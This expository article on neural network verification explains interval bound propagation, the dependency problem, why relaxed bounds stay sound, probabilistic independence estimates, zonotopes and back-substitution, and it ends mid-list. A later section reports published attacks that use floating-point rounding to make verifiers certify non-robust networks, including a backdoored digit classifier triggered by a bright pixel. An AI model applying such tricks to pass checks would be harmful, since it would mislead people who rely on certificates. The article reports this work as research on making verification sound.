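# Treating intermediate variables as independent in neural network verification

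## The verification problem and the independence relaxation

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A common case is image classification, where a network labels a picture of a handwritten digit correctly and its user wants to know whether any small change to the brightness of the pixels could alter the label. Researchers call a change that does so an adversarial perturbation. There are far too many changed pictures to run through the network one by one, and a search that fails to find a harmful change does not prove that none exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), a standard attack, run for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, failed to make a small network misread an image of an eight, but an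 exhaustive search found a change within the same size limit that made the network read it as a two.

Many verifiers instead compute outer bounds on each intermediate value in the network, layer by layer, up to the output. The intermediate values depend on one another because they all depend on the same inputs, and tracking these dependencies takes a lot of computation. The independence relaxation ignores them and lets each value vary freely within its own range. This greatly reduces the computation and keeps the verifier's conclusions valid, but the bounds may become too wide to prove anything.

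### Networks, properties and verifiers

Each layer of a feed-forward network multiplies the vector of values from the previous layer by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each entry of the result. Each entry is a neuron. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is unstable if its input is negative for some points in the input set and positive for others. All other neurons are linear on that set, so the difficulty of verifying a ReLU network comes from the unstable ones.

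A verification problem consists of a network and what *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls an input specification and an output specification. The input specification is usually one interval per input. For robustness around a reference picture, it admits every picture in which no pixel differs from the reference by more than a small number ε. The output specification is usually a linear inequality. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the quantity of interest is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), the property holds if the smallest margin over the input set is above zero, and any input with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample. A lower bound above zero on the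 smallest margin is therefore enough for a proof, even if the exact minimum is unknown.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verification algorithm as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A bound is sound if no permitted input can violate it. An exact verifier is both sound and complete, and with enough time it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A sound but incomplete verifier can fail to prove a true property. When it fails, it provides no counterexample, so the property could be true or false.

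### The box rule

A box is a set with one interval per variable and no relation between the variables. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, starts from the box of permitted inputs and computes a new box after every layer from the box before it. Gowal and colleagues describe each box by its centre c and its radius r, a vector of half-widths. The rule for a linear layer is then

- new centre: Wc + b
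- new radius: |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values stand for the worst case. Each incoming value can deviate from its centre in either direction, and for any one output entry there is a combination of deviations that all push the same way, so their sizes add up. For a ReLU the rule is simpler still. The function never decreases, so the verifier applies it to both endpoints: [−2, 3] becomes [0, 3], and [−2, −1] becomes [0, 0]. After the last layer, the lower end of the correct class's score minus the upper end of a rival's score is a lower bound on the margin. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network. Current work uses the same rule, for example *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026).

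If the incoming values can take every combination in their box, the interval the rule computes for each entry of a single layer is that entry's exact range. The verifier loses precision when it combines these intervals into a new box, because the box contains every combination of the entries, including ones that no input produces.

### A worked example

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the loss with a toy network for an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance x of an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the steering angle is at most 20.

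The input box has centre (5, 3) and radius (1, 2). By the box rule, the first hidden neuron has centre 2·5 + 3·3 = 19 and radius 2·1 + 3·2 = 8, so its interval is [11, 27]. The second has centre 8 and radius 3, so its interval is [5, 11]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The output has centre 19 − 8 = 11 and radius 8 + 3 = 11, so its interval is [0, 22]. Since 22 exceeds 20, the verifier cannot prove the property.

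Yet the property is true. The output simplifies to (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which ranges over [6, 16]. To reach 22, the first hidden neuron would have to be at 27 and the second at 5. The first reaches 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1, so no single input meets both conditions. When x = 6 and y = 5, the second neuron is at 11 and the output is 16. Similarly, the lower limit of 0 would require x = 4 and y = 1 for the first neuron but x = 6 and y = 5 for the second.

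Both ReLUs are linear over the input range in this example, so all the lost precision comes from ignoring the dependence between the two hidden neurons. When the two neurons' values are plotted against each other, the pairs that real inputs produce form a thin parallelogram with an area of 8. The box around it has an area of 16 · 6 = 96, so eleven twelfths of the box consists of pairs that cannot occur.

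*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the IBP box with the optimal box, the smallest box that contains every output the network can produce. It defines tightness as the width of the optimal box divided by the width of the IBP box. Tightness is 1 when the two boxes are the same, and here it is 10/22, or about 0.45. For purely linear layers, the paper attributes the difference to when the calculation takes absolute values. If the example's two weight matrices are multiplied first, terms of opposite sign cancel, leaving the weights 1 and 2 and a radius of 1·1 + 2·2 = 5. IBP takes absolute values in each layer before multiplying, which gives the weights 3 and 4 and a radius of 3·1 + 4·2 = 11.

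Such a gap can also determine whether a classifier is certified. Mao and colleagues give a small ReLU network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, for which the rival class's score minus the correct class's score is at most −0.3. The network is therefore robust, but IBP's upper bound on that difference is +0.6, so IBP cannot certify it.

### The dependency problem

The same effect occurs in interval arithmetic, which dates from the 1950s and calculates with ranges instead of numbers. Practitioners call it the dependency problem. When a variable occurs more than once in a formula, interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as a separate variable with the same range. For x between 0 and 1, it evaluates x − x as [−1, 1]. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007), a paper on an interval-arithmetic library, gives the example of 2x − x on the same range. The result is [−1, 2], which does not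 even establish that the expression is non-negative. Wang and colleagues introduce the problem for neural networks with the same expression.

Treating dependent quantities as independent can make bounds much too wide. In a survey of verification methods in numerical computing, Rump gives the example of Newton's method for the square root of 2, which repeatedly replaces x by x − (x² − 2)/(2x). Starting from an ordinary number near the root, five iterations give about 16 correct digits. Starting from the interval [1.4, 1.5], five iterations in naive interval arithmetic give roughly [−12.2, 8.5], because x appears three times in the formula and interval arithmetic lets each occurrence take a different value in every iteration.

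If every variable occurs at most once in an expression, interval evaluation gives the exact range, apart from rounding. Rump credits the formulation of this theorem to Moore in 1966 and notes that Sunaga apparently knew the result ten years earlier. Neural networks are far from meeting this condition, because an input occurs in the formula for an output once for every path between them. Wang and colleagues tested their verifier on collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of fifty neurons. If each layer is fully connected to the next, an input reaches an output along 50⁶ paths, or more than 15 billion.

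Interval analysts have two old remedies. One is to rewrite the formula so that variables occur less often, as when (2x + 3y) − (x + y) becomes x + 2y. The other is to work on narrower intervals, so that the values assigned to different occurrences of the same variable can differ less. Splitting the range of y at 3 in the aircraft example gives output intervals of [2, 16] and [6, 20], and their union, [2, 20], is just tight enough to prove the property.

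In what follows, "independent" means free to vary separately, which is what Ferson and Kreinovich call nondependence. They define dependence between intervals as any restriction on which values can occur together, and nondependence as the absence of restrictions, which they distinguish from independence in probability theory. Wang and colleagues write that interval arithmetic assumes the operands of a neuron to be independent, and *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) describes repeated occurrences of a variable as "decorrelated". Neither term refers to probabilities here.

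Whether a combination of values is possible is a separate question from how likely it is or whether the values are correlated. The pair (27, 5) is missing from the aircraft example because no input produces it. If an input produced it even once in a billion flights, a sound bound would have to allow for it. Two quantities can also be strongly correlated while every combination of their values remains possible, in which case a box around them contains only possible pairs. Rump's illustration involves no randomness. Two numbers known only to lie in [3.14, 3.15] differ by something between −0.01 and 0.01, but if both intervals are known to enclose the number π, the difference is zero.

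### Where a verifier can cut a link

**Between neurons.** IBP treats all the neurons in a layer as independent. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, break a ReLU network into elementary operations, which shows exactly where the dependence is lost. Scaling an interval, applying a ReLU to it and adding two unrelated intervals all give exact results. Only copying is inexact. When two neurons need the same value x, the possible pairs (x, x) form a diagonal line, but interval analysis replaces this line with the full square.

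**Between error terms.** Some methods use zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms that each range over [−1, 1]. Because the terms are shared, x − x is exactly 0. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier has to add a new error term to cover the bend. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an example in which the ReLU's input is a single error term ε₁ and its output becomes 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂. The true value of ε₂ is 2|ε₁| − 1, so ε₁ determines it, but the method lets it vary freely. Two neurons with this same input each receive their own new term, so their difference, which is always zero, gets the range [−0.5, 0.5], compared with [−1, 1] using boxes.

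**Between layers.** A verifier that passes only a box from one layer to the next discards the relation between the new layer and everything before it. Even the smallest possible box after the first layer may contain unreachable points, which the next layer then processes as if they were reachable. This repeated enclosure of boxes in larger boxes is traditionally called the wrapping effect, a name that *InTAct* (2025), a paper on continual learning, also uses. Later operations can greatly magnify an early loss of precision. In one of Rump's examples, the dependency problem raises the upper bound on an intermediate quantity to 32, although the quantity stays below 2.7. The next operation is a hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially, so the final upper bound is about 3.9 · 10¹³, while the true maximum is 6.7.

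**Between the components of a sum.** A score is a sum of contributions, and a verifier may maximize each contribution separately and add the results. The total is never too low, but it can be too high because the contributions may reach their maxima at different inputs. A verifier may also bound a margin, which is the difference of two scores, by bounding each score separately. Suppose a last hidden neuron h lies in [0, 1] and the two scores are 3h and 2h. Separate bounds on the scores allow a margin as low as 0 − 2 = −2, although the margin is h and never negative. Gowal and colleagues avoid this source of looseness by merging the subtraction into the last linear layer before computing any bounds.

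Some properties compare two runs of a network, such as runs on two inputs that are close together. Bounding each run separately loses the relationship between them, even if each bound is exact. The aircraft network's output, x + 2y, lies in [6, 16] in each run, so separate bounds allow the two outputs to differ by up to 10. But if x and y each differ by at most 0.1 between the runs, the outputs can differ by at most 0.3.

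The reason to accept any of these losses is to save computing time. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, and the running time of every known algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Mao and colleagues point out that computing the optimal box of a ReLU network is also intractable. Gowal and colleagues allowed an exact solver up to ten minutes per image to check their trained networks, whereas an IBP bound takes the time of two forward passes. Wang and colleagues combined intervals with symbolic formulas and repeated splitting of the inputs, and report an average speed-up of 200 times over Reluplex, a solver-based verifier. They proved one property of the collision-avoidance networks within 4 hours, whereas Reluplex had run for more than 5 days without an answer.

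## When the bounds are valid

A verifier that treats linked values as independent drops the requirement that they all come from the same input. Dropping a requirement from any optimization problem can lower the minimum or raise the maximum, but never the reverse, so the bounds from the independence relaxation remain valid.

### The copying argument

Suppose a quantity is the sum f(x) + g(x), where x ranges over a set X of permitted inputs, and give each function its own copy of the input. The problem is then to minimize f(x₁) + g(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ both lie in X and x₁ = x₂. Now drop the condition x₁ = x₂. Every pair that satisfied it is still available and has the same value as before, so the minimum cannot rise. Nothing connects the two terms any longer, so the smallest total is the smallest value of f plus the smallest value of g. The same reasoning applies to the maximum, which gives

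- min (f + g) ≥ min f + min g
- max (f + g) ≤ max f + max g

The two minima are equal exactly when a single input minimizes both functions. No input does this in the aircraft example, so the lower bound is 0 rather than 6. Some verifiers penalize differences between the copies instead of ignoring them, which can tighten the bound while keeping it valid.

The argument extends to a whole network layer by layer. Let Sₖ be the set of value vectors that layer k produces on the permitted inputs, and let Bₖ be the verifier's box for that layer. Bₖ contains Sₖ for every k, by induction. At the input, B₀ contains S₀ because it contains all permitted inputs. Now suppose Bₖ contains Sₖ. Every vector in Sₖ₊₁ is the output of layer k+1 for some vector in Sₖ, and that vector also lies in Bₖ. The box rule gives each neuron in layer k+1 an interval that contains its value at every point of Bₖ, so the output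 vector lies in Bₖ₊₁. The last box therefore contains every output the network can produce on the permitted inputs.

When the verifier assembles the new box, it in effect gives each neuron its own copy of the previous layer's values. In the terms of Mirman and colleagues, this step is sound because the square contains the diagonal it replaces. By induction, any chain of sound steps is also sound. The sets don't have to be boxes and can have any shape, as long as they contain all the values that can occur.

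### What the argument requires

Every range used in a step must be valid. Suppose someone ran the aircraft network on only two inputs, (5, 2) and (5, 4), and took the observed values as the ranges of the hidden neurons. These ranges would be [16, 22] and [7, 9], and the box rule would give an output interval of [7, 15]. But the input (6, 5) gives an output of 16. The arithmetic after the first step is correct, but the ranges it starts from are too narrow. Some training methods deliberately use boxes that are too small, which is harmless as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network.

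Every later step must also be sound. To find the lower end of h₁ − h₂, a verifier must subtract the upper end of h₂ from the lower end of h₁. If it instead subtracted the lower end from the lower end and the upper from the upper, it would get [11 − 5, 27 − 11] = [6, 16] for the aircraft network. This is the exact range, but only because both hidden neurons increase with x and y, so they reach their extremes together. If h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, the same rule gives [0, 0], although the difference ranges from −1 to 1. A verifier can use a dependence between neurons to tighten a bound only if that dependence is known to hold.

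Finally, verification needs a lower bound on the margin. The relaxed minimum is one, but the smallest margin found by an attack is not, because another input may have a smaller margin. Relaxed bounds also support only claims about all inputs. The interval [0, 22] proves that the steering angle never exceeds 22, but not that some input brings it above 20.

A violation in the relaxed set is therefore not a counterexample. The verifier can still run the network on the inputs that the separate copies took to check whether any of them violates the property. In the aircraft example, the two inputs behind the bound of 22 give actual outputs of 16 and 6, both within the limit, so the result is inconclusive. If the verifier then splits the input set, the bound stays valid as long as the pieces cover the whole set, because the minimum over the set is the smallest of the minima over the pieces.

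### Statistical independence

Assuming statistical independence is different, because it can give a wrong answer when the assumption is false. Suppose a system fails exactly when two components both fail, and each component fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the system fails with probability 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. If both components fail exactly when a shared power supply fails, the probability is 0.1. Both cases are consistent with the individual probabilities, so 0.01 is not an upper bound.

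The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, hold under any dependence. For two events A and B with probabilities p and q,

- max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)
- max(p, q) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, p + q)

The probability that both events occur cannot exceed the probability of either one, so its upper limit is min(p, q). If p + q exceeds 1, the events must overlap with probability at least p + q − 1, which gives the lower limit. The limits for "A or B" follow because its probability is p + q minus the probability of the overlap. Some joint distribution attains each limit, so no narrower bounds are valid without further information. Much as in the copying argument, the true joint distribution is one of many with the given individual probabilities, so the largest value over all of them is at least the true value.

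How much the independence assumption matters depends on the question. Under independence, the probability that at least one of the two components fails is 0.19, close to the Fréchet upper bound of 0.2. If a system fails only when three such components all fail, its failure probability is 0.001 under independence but could be as high as 0.1 without it.

### Estimates that can be revised

Multiplying probabilities can still give a reasonable guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose to study such guesses systematically. If nothing is known about how X and Y are related, their default estimate for the expected value of XY is the product of the two expected values. Anyone who later notices a connection should revise the estimate.

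Christiano and colleagues use twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, as one example. A number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N. Known corrections raise this by about 30%. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probability of 1 accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

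Another example is a small logic circuit with three random input bits. Two of its gates each output 1 with probability 3/8, and the final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of these two does. Assuming independence gives 2 · (3/8) · (5/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. This is almost twice the true probability of 2/8, because the two gates share an input and usually agree. The Fréchet bounds give a range from 0 to 6/8, which contains the true value but is too wide to be very informative.

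Taking the middle of a valid range does not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider an estimator that returns the midpoint of the narrowest proved interval. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The estimates add up to 2, although the four products always add up to 1.

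Setting every unknown correlation to zero can also give impossible results. In another example, X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. Setting the unknown covariance of X with Z to zero gives (X − 2Y + Z)² an expected value of −1.2, although a square is never negative. The known covariances require the covariance of X with Z to be between 0.62 and 1, so a worst-case calculation puts the expected value between 0.04 and 0.8. The estimation method that Christiano and colleagues develop in detail makes this kind of error, and they consider the method inadequate.

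A newly proved inequality can narrow a valid interval but never makes it invalid, whereas a correct argument can move an estimate further from the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this to move the estimate far from the true value.

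The case for such estimates is that proofs may be infeasible. Christiano and colleagues doubt that anyone should expect formal proofs even for very simple properties of very small models. Testing on examples is unreliable for rare failures and unfamiliar kinds of input. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ random samples, but analyzing a circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish them with exponentially less work. The paper lists six properties that a good general estimator should have, such as consistency with proofs, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that has them all.

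Even a good estimate of this kind cannot replace a bound for robustness against an attacker, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random and needs only one that makes the network fail. An estimate is more useful when inputs arrive at random and the question is how often the network will fail.

### Rounding errors

The proof of validity assumes exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of every operation. In the common 64-bit format, the relative error of a single operation is at most 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 · 10⁻¹⁶, but the order of the operations can make a large difference to the final result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi et al., 2021) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. If the computer works from left to right, it gets 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰.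 If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first, it gets the correct answer, 2020.

Rounding can invalidate a bound in two ways. The verifier's arithmetic may move the lower end of an interval up or the upper end down, so that the interval no longer contains every possible value. The network also runs in floating-point arithmetic, so its output can differ from that of the real-valued function the verifier analyzed.

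In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for cases in which such errors produce false guarantees. They used MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimization with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for color photographs, and selected 32 certified images for each. They then darkened each image until MIPVerify only just certified it. Near the darkened image, they looked for the permitted input with the smallest margin and randomly changed its pixels by at most 2 · 10⁻⁷, keeping it within the permitted limits.

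Jia and Rinard repeated this for five common implementations of the network's convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input that the network misclassified, although MIPVerify had certified that none existed. They found such an input in 32 of the 64 cases for the implementation that used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate. They chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so these numbers do not measure how often certificates for ordinary images are wrong.

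Looser bounds gave some accidental protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that bounds neurons with linear functions, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. This protection can fail if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron whose largest possible input is exactly zero in real arithmetic. CROWN treated the neuron as never active and certified the network, but rounding errors could activate it, and Jia and Rinard found misclassified inputs for all five implementations. The attack works because verifiers often merge consecutive linear layers into one, so they calculate differently from the deployed network. In exact arithmetic, merging layers is harmless and avoids the loss in the aircraft example.

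Zombori and colleagues designed networks in which a rounding error changes the output completely. One neuron has a maximum value of ω − ω + 1, where ω is a weight of at least 2⁵⁴. The correct result is 1, but adding in the order ω + 1 − ω gives 0, so an entire class disappears from the verifier's calculation. They tested MIPVerify on 17 values of ω combined with 500 values of another parameter, and it missed the violation in all 8,500 cases with each of three solvers.

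Such a large weight is easy to notice, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of smaller weights. This version still fooled the verifier in almost every case. They used this construction to add a backdoor to a digit classifier. The verification results stay the same, but a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner triggers behavior the attacker has chosen. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack, though they conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible.

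### Outward rounding and deployed networks

The standard remedy in interval arithmetic is outward rounding, which rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. With three decimal digits, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334]. The computed interval then always contains the exact one, so the induction holds again for the real-valued network.

The deployed network may still produce an output outside the verifier's bounds. Suppose ω = 2⁵⁴ and the verifier calculates ω − ω + 1 from left to right. No rounding is necessary, so it gets the interval [1, 1]. If the deployed network instead calculates ω + 1 − ω from left to right, it gets 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier had used the same order as the network, outward rounding would have produced [0, 4], which contains both results.

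*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this difference between the theoretical network and its deployment. Zombori and colleagues had earlier exploited numerical errors inside the solver. Sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not make those errors, but the 2025 paper constructs networks that mislead them too. It illustrates the problem with a classifier that has three deployments, one of which swaps the two classes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also deal with networks as they run in floating-point arithmetic.

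The order of operations can even vary between runs of the same network. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking neural network computations on different hardware, attributes this to parallel sums, merged operations and task scheduling. Some software always gives the same result, but it makes the computation slower.

A verifier can instead allow for every order of addition by widening its intervals. The error of adding n numbers in any order is at most roughly (n − 1) · 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values, a standard result in numerical analysis. For the three terms ω, −ω and 1, with ω = 2⁵⁴, this bound is about 8, so the interval becomes roughly [−7, 9], which is too wide to be very useful. The widening is far smaller for ordinary weights.

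This limit applies to direct sums, so an implementation such as Winograd's needs its own error analysis. Jia and Rinard recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. The *TAO* protocol combines worst-case rounding bounds with tighter thresholds based on percentiles of measured errors. The measured thresholds help detect suspicious results, but a rare run may exceed them, so they cannot replace worst-case bounds in a proof.

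Jia and Rinard also describe a way to remove the discrepancy completely. If every activation is a multiple of a number s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If this spacing is more than twice the largest possible error of any implementation, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function.

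## Methods that keep linear dependence on the input

The box rule stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, not how its value depends on the inputs. A verifier can also store a linear formula in the inputs for each neuron. When a later sum combines two neurons, the verifier adds their formulas, and terms of opposite sign cancel. An unstable ReLU is not linear, so the verifier has to give up some precision there, and the methods below differ mainly in what they give up.

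### Rewriting the calculation

A verifier can sometimes avoid losing precision by rearranging the calculation before it computes any intervals. One example is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Classifiers apply it to their final scores, and transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use it in their inner layers. For two scores a and b, the first probability is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).

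Suppose both scores, a and b, lie in [0, 1]. The numerator eᵃ then lies in [1, 2.72] and the denominator eᵃ + eᵇ in [2, 5.44]. Dividing one interval by the other gives [0.18, 1.36], which includes probabilities above 1. The bounds are loose because a occurs in both the numerator and the denominator, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. Dividing the numerator and denominator by eᵃ gives 1/(1 + e^(b−a)), in which each score occurs once. Since b − a lies in [−1, 1], the exact range of the probability is [0.27, 0.73].

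*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same form for any number of classes, with one exponential for each rival score. The first score now occurs several times, but raising it lowers every exponential and so raises the probability, which means the interval is still exact for a box of scores. The verifier also avoids multiplying two uncertain quantities. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still splits the softmax into a numerator and the reciprocal of a denominator, but it bounds these pieces with linear functions instead of intervals.

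Even exact intervals for the individual probabilities don't capture how they depend on each other. In the two-score example, the box allows the probabilities to add up to anything from 0.54 to 1.46. Wei and colleagues add the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Separate intervals can also overstate the differences between probabilities. With three scores in [0, 1], they allow the first probability to be 0.42 below the second, but the largest possible gap is 0.36. This is because the first probability is smallest when the third score is 1, whereas the second is largest when the third score is 0. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) expresses all the probabilities in the same underlying variables, so a later subtraction accounts for their dependence on each other.

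The bounds also depend on the choice of intermediate variable. With d = b − a, a verifier can compute the probability p in two steps, either as q = 1 + eᵈ and p = 1/q or as r = −ln(1 + eᵈ) and p = eʳ. Both routes describe the same function, but bounding each step separately gives different results. When d ranges over [−2, 2], the probability at d = 0 is 0.5, and the formulas of Wei and colleagues bound it to [0.21, 0.79] by the first route and [0.32, 0.67] by the second. Earlier bounds, which replace both steps of the first route with straight lines, give [0.21, 0.91].

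Merging the last layer with the margin also removes a repeated variable. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer has an interval of half-width r, and its weights in the scores of the correct class and a rival class are s and t. If the verifier bounds the two scores separately, the neuron contributes (|s| + |t|)r to the half-width of the margin. If the verifier subtracts the weights first, the neuron contributes only |s − t|r. Merging therefore reduces the half-width by 2r·min(|s|, |t|) when the weights have the same sign, but doesn't change it when they have opposite signs.

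Gowal and colleagues found that merging gave their trained networks a "small but consistent" improvement, especially those with limited capacity. Later work such as *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) assumes the merged layer.

### Symbolic intervals

A verifier cannot merge two hidden layers in this way, because there is a ReLU between them. But a stable ReLU either leaves its input unchanged or outputs zero, so if its input is a linear formula, its output is too. Wang and colleagues use this in their verifier, ReluVal, which stores a symbolic interval for each neuron instead of two numbers. A symbolic interval consists of two linear formulas in the inputs, which are lower and upper bounds on the neuron's value.

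To compute the upper formula for a neuron in the next layer, the verifier uses the upper formula of each incoming neuron with a positive weight and the lower formula of each one with a negative weight. For the lower formula, it does the opposite. If all neurons are stable, the two formulas remain identical and the final range is exact. For the aircraft network, the formula is x + 2y and the range is [6, 16].

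At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the formulas with numerical bounds. Suppose the second hidden neuron of the aircraft network receives x + y − 6 instead of x + y. Its input lies in [−1, 5], so the verifier records its output as [0, 5] and discards its relation to x and y. The network's output is 2x + 3y minus this neuron's output, which gives [11, 27] − [0, 5] = [6, 27], while the true range is [11, 22]. The box rule also gives [6, 27], so the formulas do not tighten the bound in this case.

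### Affine forms and error terms

Zonotopes retain part of the relation at an unstable neuron. Each value in a zonotope is an affine form, a centre plus multiples of shared error terms. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) represents a zonotope as a centre c and a matrix G with one column for each error term. A linear layer maps these exactly to Wc + b and WG.

Now let z be the input of an unstable ReLU, with l ≤ z ≤ u. The verifier draws a line through the origin with slope λ = u/(u − l). The ReLU's output is never below this line. It exceeds the line by nothing at z = 0 and by λ|l| at both ends of the interval. A new error term e covers this range:

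- ReLU(z) = λz + λ|l|/2 + (λ|l|/2)e

For an input x in [−1, 1], the slope is 1/2 and the result is x/2 + 1/4 + e/4. *PaRoT* (2020), which describes a framework for training robust networks, derives the slope by finding the smallest-area parallelogram around the graph of the activation function. In this example, the parallelogram has an area of 1, and the box around the same graph has an area of 2.

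The shared variable x can now cancel in later layers. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its range is [0, 1]. Boxes give [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2]. The affine forms of the two terms are x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4 and −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4. The x terms cancel when these are added, leaving 1/2 + (e₁ + e₂)/4, which has the exact range [0, 1].

The difference of two neurons that both compute ReLU(x) still gets the range [−1/2, 1/2] instead of 0, because the verifier now treats e₁ and e₂ as independent when they are equal in both examples. Ignoring this equality does not widen the range of the sum, since both terms reach their highest and lowest values together. In the difference, the verifier pairs the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other, which no input produces. If it detected that the neurons were identical, it could give them the same error term and obtain 0. Neurons with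 similar but not identical inputs have different errors, so it could not simply reuse the term.

An affine form can also give looser bounds than a box. The form x/2 + 1/4 + e/4 has range [−1/2, 1], reaching −1/2 when x and e are both −1, while the box is [0, 1] because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A verifier can store both and use whichever bound is tighter. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes the verifier DeepZ as doing this, with two numerical bounds beside each zonotope expression, and gives an automated proof that DeepZ's rules are sound.

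*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, which also handles the smooth activation functions tanh and sigmoid and accounts for floating-point errors. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons and a perturbation limit of 0.1, it verified 97% of the cases in an average of 133 seconds each. A verifier of this kind stores one column for each input and another for each unstable neuron it has passed, so the amount of computation increases with depth.

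*Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) compares the width of the output intervals on six networks. On one with four layers of 1,024 neurons and input intervals 0.02 wide, the average output width was 1,088.51 with boxes and 9.35 with affine forms. Affine forms increased the mean running time on a CPU from 0.058 to 0.093 seconds. With input intervals 0.1 wide, the output widths were about 5,385 with boxes and 843 with affine forms.

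They also tested a "symbolic" method that writes the ReLU's output as λz plus a new variable between 0 and λ|l|. This is the affine form's relaxation with the error term rescaled, so the widths should be identical in exact arithmetic, but the symbolic method gave widths of 1.20 and 4.85 on the same two tests. The paper does not explain the difference, so its results are better evidence of a large gain over boxes than of the gain's exact size.

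### Back-substitution

The methods so far work forward from the inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which starts at the neuron being bounded and works back, a process called back-substitution. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which uses the same approach.

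The verifier encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines, which it takes from the triangle relaxation, the tightest convex set around a single ReLU. The upper line joins the ends of the graph and has the formula u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound on an output, the verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
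2. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative.
3. It substitutes the weights and biases of the layer before, which gives a formula in that layer's neurons, and collects terms.
4. It repeats the last two steps until only inputs remain.

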